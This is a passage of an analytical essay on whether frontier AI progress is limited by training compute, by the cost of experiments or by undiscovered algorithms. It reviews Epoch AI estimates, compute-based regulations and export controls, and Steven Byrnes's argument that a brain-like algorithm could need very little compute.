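A developer with less compute could try to use it more efficiently. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether a laboratory with a tenth of the compute could compete at the frontier. His main point is that an efficiency gain closes the gap only if it helps the smaller laboratory more than the larger one. If both adopt a method that doubles the value of their compute, the gap is still tenfold.

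In Mertens and colleagues' data, shared methods improved compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. At that pace, a developer would need ideas nearly two years ahead of the rest of the field to gain a tenfold advantage in efficiency.

Ho sees some reasons why a poorer laboratory might invent faster. Because it is short of compute, it has to look for methods that use less, and DeepSeek has produced several influential ones. A poorer laboratory can also take more risks, because a failed training run costs it less.

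Ho finds the reasons to think scale is the barrier stronger. Testing whether an idea works at larger sizes takes a lot of compute, and experiments already account for most of what laboratories spend on research computing. Some methods, including the Transformer, also save more compute in larger runs. Richer laboratories can also hire the best people. Ho estimates early-career research pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after he adjusts for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. He adds that scaling laws, reasoning models and modern Transformer-based language models all came from OpenAI and Google.

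This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Ho concedes in a footnote that these inventions may not have required much compute, and the low cost of the first Transformer's published experiments supports that point. Google's wealth may have mattered mainly because it let the company employ the researchers.

Laboratories can also catch up by copying, but frontier laboratories likewise read their poorer rivals' papers and hire their staff. A laboratory that copies a new method still needs months to train a model with it, and Ho points out that the leader keeps working during that time. He thinks the follower gains most from training on a stronger model's outputs, perhaps a factor of several, but he doubts the gain is as large as a factor of ten.

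Ho says his evidence for this conclusion is limited and that he can't rule out a breakthrough large enough to overcome the gap. Reasoning models were nearly such a breakthrough. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4×10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek nearly matched o1 on some tests with perhaps a tenth of the compute. But OpenAI had shown that the approach worked several months earlier, so the case is better evidence that a follower can use less compute to catch up than that it can take the lead.

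### Policies that treat compute as the bottleneck

Governments have based rules on the idea that a capable model requires a large training run. Compute is convenient to regulate because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it is trained.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, work to reduce them and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can apply it to models below the threshold.

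California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The largest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one.

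At 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, reaching the European threshold costs about $14 million in chip time, and reaching the Californian one costs about $140 million. A fixed number of operations gets cheaper every year, so these thresholds will gradually cover developers who are far from the frontier. They can also miss capable models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took less than half the compute specified in the European threshold.

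The United States applies the same reasoning to countries through export controls. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. It can try to limit how many chips a Chinese developer has to run a published algorithm, which it cannot take back.

How well export controls work depends on enforcement and on how many chips China can make itself. Ho thinks that the controls and the slow growth of Chinese chip production make it unlikely that the gap in compute will narrow much within two or three years. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

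### Large runs that disappointed

The largest training run has not always produced the best model, so scale cannot be all that matters. Ho judges that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic, a more successful rival. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a stronger model than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but reportedly took less compute to train.

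Defenders of the scale view can accept the Grok example. They claim that a developer needs a great deal of compute to compete, which is consistent with some developers using it badly. Mertens and colleagues found that this happens often. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to reach the same performance. Errors in the compute estimates probably account for some of this spread. With differences that large, a smaller training run will sometimes beat a bigger one.

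GPT-5 is harder to explain in this way, because Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis. When they added ten of them, progress at the frontier looked less dependent on scale, although compute was still the largest factor. GPT-5 does show that the size of the final training run is a poor measure of what a model required. But on Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI had more compute than any other developer at the end of 2025. It had enough to experiment with reinforcement learning until a smaller run gave a better result, so a newcomer with enough money for GPT-5's final run would still have lacked the experiments that made that run successful.

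Z.ai's progress is harder to reconcile with a high barrier. In October 2026 its GLM-5.3 was the best openly available model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, and it matched the scores the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The index covers a single field, and Z.ai has probably increased its spending since 2025 and may have learned from its rivals' published methods and outputs. Even so, it came that close in this field after spending about a nineteenth as much as Anthropic on compute in 2025.

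## The case that finding out what works costs the most

On another view of frontier costs, the main expense is finding out what works, through experiments like those that made GPT-5's final run possible. The core algorithm does not determine the rest of the training recipe. A choice that works in a small model can fail in a large one, and theory rarely predicts which choices will work, so developers pay for experiments. The final recipe may be short, but on this view most of the budget went into ruling out the alternatives.

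### How much research compute goes to final runs

The main evidence comes from Denain and Wu, who compared three developers' spending on research compute with the probable cost of the final runs of their released models. For the two Chinese companies, they took the spending from listing documents, using the four quarters up to September 2025 for MiniMax and up to June 2025 for Z.ai. They matched this spending with the models each company released one quarter later, because a developer pays for most of the computing some months before a release.

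They then estimated the operations in each final run and converted them to dollars. Since nobody outside the companies knows the exact utilization or price, they ran a simulation with 50,000 random draws. In most draws, utilization was between 15% and 35% for the main phase of training, and a chip-hour cost between $1.50 and $3.00. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, but the article gives inconsistent ranges for its utilization, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would raise the estimated cost of the final runs.

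| Developer | Research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs | Research compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $4.40 |
| MiniMax without its Hailuo models | $141 million | 12.2% | $17 million | $8.20 |

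MiniMax's share depends heavily on one product, the video generator Hailuo 02. The company disclosed too little about it for a firm estimate. Denain and Wu's median estimate of its training cost is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out Hailuo's final runs but still counts its experiments in the total. The total is also in doubt, because a separate Epoch AI breakdown gives MiniMax almost the same research compute, $142 million, for only three of the four quarters. If that is right, the full-year total is higher and all of MiniMax's shares are lower.

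The OpenAI estimate relies on weaker sources. Journalists saw documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. According to Epoch AI, the documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which gives $2 billion for research compute in 2024 and a total of $5 billion. Without this adjustment, the total would be $4 billion and the final runs' share would be 12%. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the share would be 8%.

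The cost of GPT-4.5's final run is a bigger source of error. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The run would have cost $130 million at the lowest values for chips, days and price per chip-hour, and $1.2 billion at the highest. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on research compute that year, so the finding that final runs took a minority of the money is fairly secure.

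The final runs' share of spending understates their share of FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during research, when jobs fail or engineers stop to look for a bug, so each dollar buys fewer useful operations. If OpenAI's experiments reached half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17% of the operations, although they took only 9.6% of the money.

Only part of the computing outside the final runs goes to finding out what works. Some of it generates synthetic data, which is closer to buying a raw material than to running an experiment. Some of it trains large models that the developer finishes but decides not to release. Some of those models taught the developer something, while others may simply have been poor products. Denain and Wu show that a final run is a small part of what a developer spends on research computing. Their figures put an upper limit on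 how much of that computing went to finding out what works, and the true amount could be well below it.

### Staff, hardware and energy

Developers also have to pay the people who find out what works. Cottier and colleagues estimated the total cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They included experiments and failed attempts as well as the final run, and counted hardware at its amortized cost.

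| Cost | Share of the total | Share without stock awards |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networks | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research and engineering staff | 29–49% | about 20–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

The staff cost estimate starts from the number of contributors listed in each model's paper, which grew from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra. For every model except Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of their working time on the project, and plausibly between 5% and 80%. They consider Gemini Ultra's 49% staff share unusually high, and attribute it partly to the low cost of Google's own chips and partly to the long list of contributors.

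This breakdown probably understates the cost of experiments. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, whereas Denain and Wu's figures imply a factor of about ten for OpenAI in 2024. The studies measure different things, since a company's total includes basic research and abandoned projects that belong to no particular model. The proportions may also have changed since GPT-4. Still, if staff make up 35% of the total when the factor is 2.2, they make up only 11% when it is ten, assuming spending on staff stays the same.

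Newer figures cover whole companies. Epoch AI divided the 2025 operating expenses of three developers as follows:

| Developer | Research compute | Compute for serving customers | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30%, with other costs | included under staff |
| MiniMax, first three quarters | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

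The Anthropic row relies on press reports of the company's projections, which put its expenses at $9.7 billion. Anthropic's prospectus has since shown higher expenses. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, which imply expenses of $12.65 billion. Compute accounted for $7.33 billion, or 58%, compared with 70% in Epoch AI's estimate.

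Compute's share then fell further. Figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* imply costs of about $17 billion for the first half of 2026, including $8.95 billion (53%) for compute and infrastructure. The other $8 billion covers sales and administration as well as research staff, so it doesn't show what Anthropic pays for ideas, but it's large enough that it's hard to argue that chips are the only large expense.

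Pay has probably risen too. Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives a figure of $350,000 a year for early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is above the median that Cottier and colleagues used for research staff of all levels.

Staff and compute costs are also becoming harder to separate. Researchers increasingly hand programming work to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, so work once counted as salaries is now partly counted as chip time. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently doubled about once a month.

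### What a single discovery costs

Individual discoveries seem to take surprisingly little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in the main phase of training Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

The dollar figures below convert his totals to the cost of repeating the experiments on H100s, at 40% utilization and $2 an hour.

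| Innovation | Purpose | Compute (FLOP) | Cost on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | the basic network design | 4.0×10¹⁹ | $56 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | computes attention with less use of slow memory | 6.2×10²⁰ | $870 |
| Grouped-query attention, 2023 | saves memory by sharing keys and values between queries | 1.9×10²¹ | $2,700 |
| Llama 3 scaling laws, 2024 | determine the best model size for a budget | 6.6×10²² | $93,000 |
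| Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 | the same, for an earlier generation | 1.05×10²³ | $147,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, 2024 | trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.85×10²³ | $541,000 |

Of the 36 innovations in the catalogue, multi-token prediction took the most operations, and nine took a negligible number. Most of these nine are ways to do the same mathematics faster, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to check that the results were as good. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Testing one scheme for splitting a model across many chips took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

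The experiments behind all 36 innovations used about 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP, which is 4% of the compute in the final training run of the largest Llama 3, and cost about $2.1 million. Academic groups produced seven of the innovations, including FlashAttention.

Barnett used the catalogue to examine how much a limit on computing power would slow the discovery of better algorithms. He found that about half of the innovations would have been possible even if no researcher could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2. The same was true of a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

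The conclusion depends on treating every innovation as equally important. If the discoveries that need more compute are also the more valuable ones, a cap that blocks half the list could block most of the benefit. Barnett leaves measuring their value to future work. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would probably learn to use less compute, making the cap less effective than his count suggests.

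Discoveries are also getting more expensive. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the dollar cost has roughly doubled each year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, or about $1.4 million of chip time at $2 an hour. That would still be a tiny share of a frontier developer's budget.

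### Why the search costs more than the discoveries

Barnett's $2.1 million is far below the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024 on research compute outside its final runs. Part of the gap comes from what Barnett could count. Companies keep many of their methods secret, and his catalogue leaves out post-training. It also includes only successes, and only the experiments that their inventors chose to publish.

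The 2017 Transformer paper illustrates the last point. Of the 18 variants of the smaller model that Vaswani and colleagues list, only two scored higher than the standard version on their development test, and both were larger models. Changes that kept the model about the same size either made it worse or didn't improve it. This suggests that the standard version was well tuned before the team made the table. Much of that tuning probably came from the "countless" variants that Niki Parmar tested, which no total includes.

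Failed ideas alone may not explain the gap. If developers tried 100 ideas for each one that Meta or DeepSeek adopted, and each attempt cost as much as the adopted idea, the bill for this catalogue would rise to $210 million, still far below $4.5 billion.

Testing methods at a larger scale can cost as much as many failed experiments. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or may interfere with another method in the training recipe. To check all 36 innovations in runs each using a tenth of the compute of the largest Llama 3, a developer would need 37 runs, one for each innovation and one without any of them for comparison. At about $5.3 million per run, the total would be nearly $200 million, more than 90 times the cost of the original experiments, and the developer still would not know how the innovations work in combination.

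Barnett acknowledges that his totals miss much of this later validation, so the catalogue fits the view that knowledge is expensive better than it first appears to. The ideas may be cheap, and many are public, but a frontier developer has to find out which ones still help at a size nobody has tried.

The cost of finding out what works depends on how well small experiments predict large runs. Meta's scaling-law experiments used less than 0.2% of the compute of the run whose size they determined. If every choice in a training recipe were this predictable, the search would be cheap. The large share of spending outside final runs suggests that many choices are harder to predict, or that developers pay for more certainty before committing to a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

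### Can more researchers replace experiments?

A developer with few chips might hope to compensate with better researchers, who would choose their experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether this works. They asked whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips, but the same question applies to human staff.

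They describe research effort with a standard formula from economics:

effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is the number of researchers, and γ is the weight of compute. The important quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and more researchers can keep making up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below one, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits what any number of researchers can achieve.

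An invented example shows how much σ affects research effort. Researchers and compute have equal weight and start at one unit each, and then the number of researchers grows 100-fold while compute stays the same. Research effort grows by a factor of 30 if σ is 2, but less than doubles if σ is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. When computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily swap one for the other should buy much more compute per researcher. In the formula, this ratio changes as follows:

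ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies would use about six times as much compute per researcher. By this measure, researchers and compute are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. The experiments that matter may be those near the size of a frontier model, which become more expensive as frontier models grow. They therefore replaced research compute with research compute divided by training compute, which gives the number of frontier-size runs that the research compute could support. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

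The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on the same press reports about OpenAI's $1 billion and $3 billion. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-size experiments constant in the second version, so that estimate really reflects changes in the number of employees. They say this result could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed much over time.

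The first estimate is not very stable either. It dropped to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements, when compute prices were calculated differently, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accordingly treats a shortage of compute for experiments as a possible rather than an established limit on research by AI systems.

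The choice between the two versions depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. A clever team with few chips can do a lot if it can learn most of what it needs from models a thousandth of the size, but it will soon run out of compute if it has to test ideas near full size. Barnett's catalogue supports the first possibility for inventing new methods. The second seems more likely for choosing the final recipe, where a developer has to know how everything works together.

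### Is the cost of knowledge a compute cost?

People who see scale as the barrier can reply that if developers find out what works by running experiments, then that knowledge also depends on compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states briefly that with more compute, researchers can run more experiments to validate their ideas. Ho argues on similar grounds that laboratories with more compute are likely to discover more. On this view, Denain and Wu's figures strengthen the case for scale, because they show that a developer needs about ten times as much compute as its final runs use.

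Z.ai's accounts for the first half of 2025 show how the same spending can support both positions. The company spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff. The table assumes that final runs took 12.3% of the research compute, the share that Denain and Wu estimated for the year to June 2025.

| Expense | Amount | Finding out what works? | Compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $23 million | no | yes |
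| Other research compute | $160 million | yes | yes |
| Staff | $72 million | yes | no |
| Share of the $255 million | | 91% | 72% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because the $160 million for other research compute belongs in both columns. Someone who counts experiments as part of the algorithm can say that Z.ai spent nine-tenths of this money on knowledge. Someone who counts them as compute can say that it spent almost three-quarters on chips. (The 91% is an upper limit, since some of the staff did other work and some of the computing produced synthetic data.)

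The split in OpenAI's 2024 spending also depends on what counts as training. By the categories in the investor documents, training cost three times as much as research. Epoch AI counts only the final runs of released models as training, and by that count everything else cost about nine times as much as training. Epoch AI notes that it is unclear what OpenAI's categories mean, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the $3 billion for "training" was spent on experiments.

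The choice of column matters when the costs change. If the price of chips halved, Z.ai would save on both its experiments and its final runs, and in that sense the scale view is correct. If another developer gave Z.ai a complete and reliable recipe, Z.ai could save most of the $160 million but would still have to pay the $23 million. An experiment's result remains useful for every later model and for any rival that learns of it, whereas a final run produces only one model.

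## The case that a different algorithm would not need the scale

Final runs and experiments are both expensive because a Transformer needs so much computation to learn. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack, and that their developers make up for it with huge amounts of compute and research. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superhuman AI.) He thinks that with the right algorithm, developers would need very little of either.

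### From the brain to one graphics card

Byrnes starts his argument with the human brain. People invented farming, science and rockets without outside help, so some learning algorithm can do these things. He doubts that language models ever will. One of his tests for human-level AI is whether a system can plan, found and grow a company to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human involved.

The brain's algorithm must also be fairly compact to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits per letter, and only part of it concerns the brain. The parameters of the largest Llama 3 model take up about 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, about a thousand times as much. The genome is too small to hold everything an adult knows, but it can hold a design and some rules for learning, so it is more like a training program than a trained model.

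Byrnes argues that the core of intelligence is in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that the cortex consists of about 100 million similar circuits that start with random settings and learn from experience. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarizes his wider view, in which this learning system works alongside a steering system of innate drives. Byrnes points out that anyone who rejects his account of the cortex still has to accept the limit that the genome sets.

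He next argues that learning algorithms differ in how much performance they get from the same compute, as published curves for the Transformer and the older LSTM network show. He concludes that today's scaling curves are irrelevant to a very different algorithm. Such an algorithm might therefore need far less compute, but his argument gives no reason to expect a reduction of any particular size.

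Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming card could run human-level AI at human speed and could also train it from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. He puts GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵ FLOP, so his guess comes to about 2×10²² FLOP, or $28,000 of chip time at 40% utilization and $2 per H100-hour. He says he won't defend the figure in this essay and refers readers to an earlier post.

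Byrnes also tentatively estimates that, once the new approach does anything that looks relevant to human-level AI, it would take "maybe 0–30 person-years" of research to reach superintelligence, AI that outthinks people in essentially every field. At $350,000 a year per researcher, that is at most about $10.5 million. By his account, the same stretch takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models.

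He bases the low number mainly on the simple core. He also draws an analogy with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but little more was needed to go far beyond that. He adds that researchers who got stuck on a detail could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers. And he can't think of an obstacle that would keep the new AI below superintelligence for long once it could do impressive things.

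The figure of 30 person-years excludes all the work done before the approach looks relevant. By Byrnes's own account, decades of work and billions of dollars have not yet produced the algorithm. Even if he is right that it would cost little to run and to finish developing, finding it would not be cheap.

### What a childhood of computation would cost

The earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), builds on Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith asked how many operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. His main method is to count the electrical pulses, or spikes, that pass through the connections between nerve cells. He estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ of these per second and allowed 1 to 100 operations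 to reproduce the effect of each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He consulted over 30 experts but called the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations in a field where little is settled.

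Byrnes used the same method with lower values, at most 10¹⁴ spikes through connections per second and one operation for each. He was also comfortable dividing the result by another 100. He reasons that a chip could run the brain's algorithm directly without imitating nerve cells, just as a laptop multiplies two numbers much faster than it can simulate the transistors of a pocket calculator doing the same calculation. He acknowledges that he doesn't justify the factor of 100. Without it, his upper bound of 10¹⁴ is close to the 8.3×10¹³ operations per second of NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card. He put the chance that a PC with this card could run human-level AI at human speed at 75%. Since he started from Carlsmith's figures, the two estimates are not independent.

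The training costs below assume that a machine has to repeat everything a brain computes in its first 18 years, or 5.7×10⁸ seconds. They use the same utilization and chip price as before.

| Brain's operations per second | Basis | Compute over 18 years (FLOP) | Cost on H100s | Relative to the largest Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Byrnes, with the extra factor of 100 | 5.7×10²⁰ | $800 | 1/67,000 |
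| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, low end | 5.7×10²¹ | $8,000 | 1/6,700 |
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes, upper bound | 5.7×10²² | $80,000 | 1/670 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, probably enough | 5.7×10²³ | $800,000 | 1/67 |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, high end | 5.7×10²⁵ | $80 million | 1.5 times |

Carlsmith's central figure supports the general claim that training could be far cheaper, though at the high end of his range the saving disappears. The claim that one gaming card would be enough is harder to defend. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, one RTX 4090 would need almost 22 years to perform as many operations as a brain does in a childhood. Byrnes says training on a single card might take many months, which would require something like his unexplained factor of 100. In practice he expects researchers to use at least ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks, but at the same 10¹⁴ rate for the brain, ten would take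 about five and a half months.

He hopes to close part of this gap by letting the system learn from many experiences at once, but it is uncertain whether a brain-like learner could do so. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes imagined ten copies that each spend an hour on a different activity, such as reading about trucks or watching a baking show. He conservatively assumed that one model could not then absorb everything they learned.

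The table also assumes that the machine learns as efficiently as a child. An engineer's brain does about 20 times as much computation in its first 20 years as in one year of work. For AI systems, Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that training could take several hundred million times as much computation as running the system for a year. At a ratio of 300 million, training a system that runs at 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, far more than any training run so far. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference and attributes it mostly to different algorithms.

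Other objections concern the hardware. A comment under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that a gaming card reaches its top speed only when multiplying dense tables of numbers, whereas activity in the brain is sparse. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell thinks training would take about 1,000 cards, because of memory rather than arithmetic. Byrnes later raised his upper estimate of what an adult brain stores from 10 gigabytes to 100, after a reader reminded him of people who have memorized thousands of books, but he kept his 75% estimate. Even 1,000 gaming cards would be a small cluster compared with the 16,000 H100s Meta used.

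### Why an existence proof is not a recipe

The brain shows that a learner with modest computing needs is possible, but not that people can work out how to build one. Carlsmith stresses that the right software may be very hard to create.

The table also leaves out what it took to develop the brain's design. Nervous systems evolved through trial and error over hundreds of millions of years, and every child is born with the result. Leaving this out is like counting the compute for an AI developer's final training run but not for the research that led to it. If much of the brain's ability is inherited, a machine that starts from a plain learning rule would need far more than one childhood's worth of learning to match it.

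Byrnes mostly rejects this objection. He accepts that evolution tuned some things, such as the learning rule's settings and the network's layout, but he thinks a small team could find adequate values by trial and error. Low training costs would help, since at $80,000 a run, 1,000 full-size experiments would cost $80 million, about as much as GPT-4's final run. The genome supports his reply less than it seems to, because it limits how long the answer can be but not how hard it is to find, just as a short mathematical proof can take centuries to discover.

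A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that the brain could contain 20 separate, difficult innovations, which the genome could easily hold. Evolution proceeds by small improvements, so each innovation should have been useful on its own, and researchers who found only some of them might first get an expensive or mediocre system. Another commenter answers that a copy of a modern steam engine may not run until the last part is in place, even though engineers developed the original through a series of cruder machines. Byrnes answers that an incomplete version would do nothing that language models can't already do, so the work of completing it would come before his 30 person-years begin. This keeps his estimate consistent but makes it hard to test, because any long period of slow progress can count as the time before the approach looked relevant.

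There may also be no undiscovered algorithm in the cortex. One commenter cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter also notes that several alternatives to the Transformer match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Some of what looks like a superior algorithm may be prior experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours draws on two decades of earlier learning. That weakens comparisons based on driving lessons, but not the cost estimates above, which already include the whole childhood.

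The brain's advantage may instead lie in how it trains. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, proposes training very large networks in unusually big steps on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets. If that worked, a new way of training familiar networks could produce a cheaper learner without a new core algorithm.

### Why has nobody found it?

Byrnes attributes to Paul Christiano the objection that someone would already have found a much better algorithm if one existed. AI companies have spent billions of dollars looking for improvements, and anyone who could train a frontier model for $28,000 would make a fortune. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier, but he gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics,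 might have an elegant proof even though nobody has found one despite a $1 million prize.

These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens when thousands of well-paid researchers are searching. A commenter has a better explanation for the delay. He argues that the compute for a human lifetime, which he puts at roughly 3×10²³ FLOP, has only recently become cheap enough for many experiments. He estimated the price in 2025 at $200,000 and expected it to fall to $30,000 within five years.

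The same commenter nevertheless expects the new approach to arrive more gradually than Byrnes does. He writes that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet reaching today's performance still took years of research. He expects an early, inefficient version of a new algorithm to become useful first on a large cluster, perhaps in combination with a language model. He forecasts that someone with a big data center would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Access to large amounts of compute would then still determine who succeeded first, even if the finished algorithm needed very little.

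Byrnes replies that training a brain-like system to imitate human text would probably hold it back. A person who hears a sentence she doesn't understand asks what it means, while a language model learns to repeat it in similar situations. The commenter answers that developers could still find some use for human data, and nobody can settle the point without knowing the algorithm.

### Could language models get there first?

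If language models reach superintelligence by themselves, an algorithm that needs less compute may come too late to matter. Byrnes doesn't think any amount of further training will get them there, but he says this is a belief he won't argue for in the essay. He also doubts that language models will discover the new algorithm on their own and expects them to remain research tools.

By early 2026 he had softened his wording. He no longer spoke of language models reaching a plateau, because they may keep improving at some things indefinitely, as chess programs do. He also supposed that their abilities would have surprised him if he had made a forecast. But he still held that they can't spend months or years building new concepts on top of other new concepts, because what they work out during a task stays in their prompt and doesn't change their parameters. He declined to describe the algorithm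 he has in mind in detail because he thinks the world isn't ready for it. His reason is coherent, but without those details outsiders can't check the intuition behind his compute estimate.

In July 2026, Steven Byrnes added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* arguing that the gradual efficiency gains of language models come from their dependence on data and compute, so those gains can't be used to predict how a brain-like system would improve.

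Yann LeCun also rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him calling them "not a viable path". His doubt concerns what these models can become. It doesn't imply that a replacement would be cheaper or could do without a large data center.

### If Byrnes is right

If the kind of successor Byrnes describes were developed, most of today's spending would turn out to be the cost of using an inefficient algorithm. A newcomer who learned the new method would not need a fortune or a team that can keep thousands of chips working together. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence. He guesses that the new approach is 5 to 25 years away, but has little confidence in either number.

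Rules that apply only to large training runs would miss these groups. A run of 2×10²² FLOP is 1/500 of the European Union's threshold, and even the run implied by Carlsmith's central figure is only about 1/18 of it. Export controls would have to stop shipments of ten chips instead of ten thousand. Byrnes thinks it would help governments only slightly to know where the giant data centers are and what they run. He worries instead about researchers who want to replace language models publishing their small experiments, but he thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this that discussing it is a waste of time.

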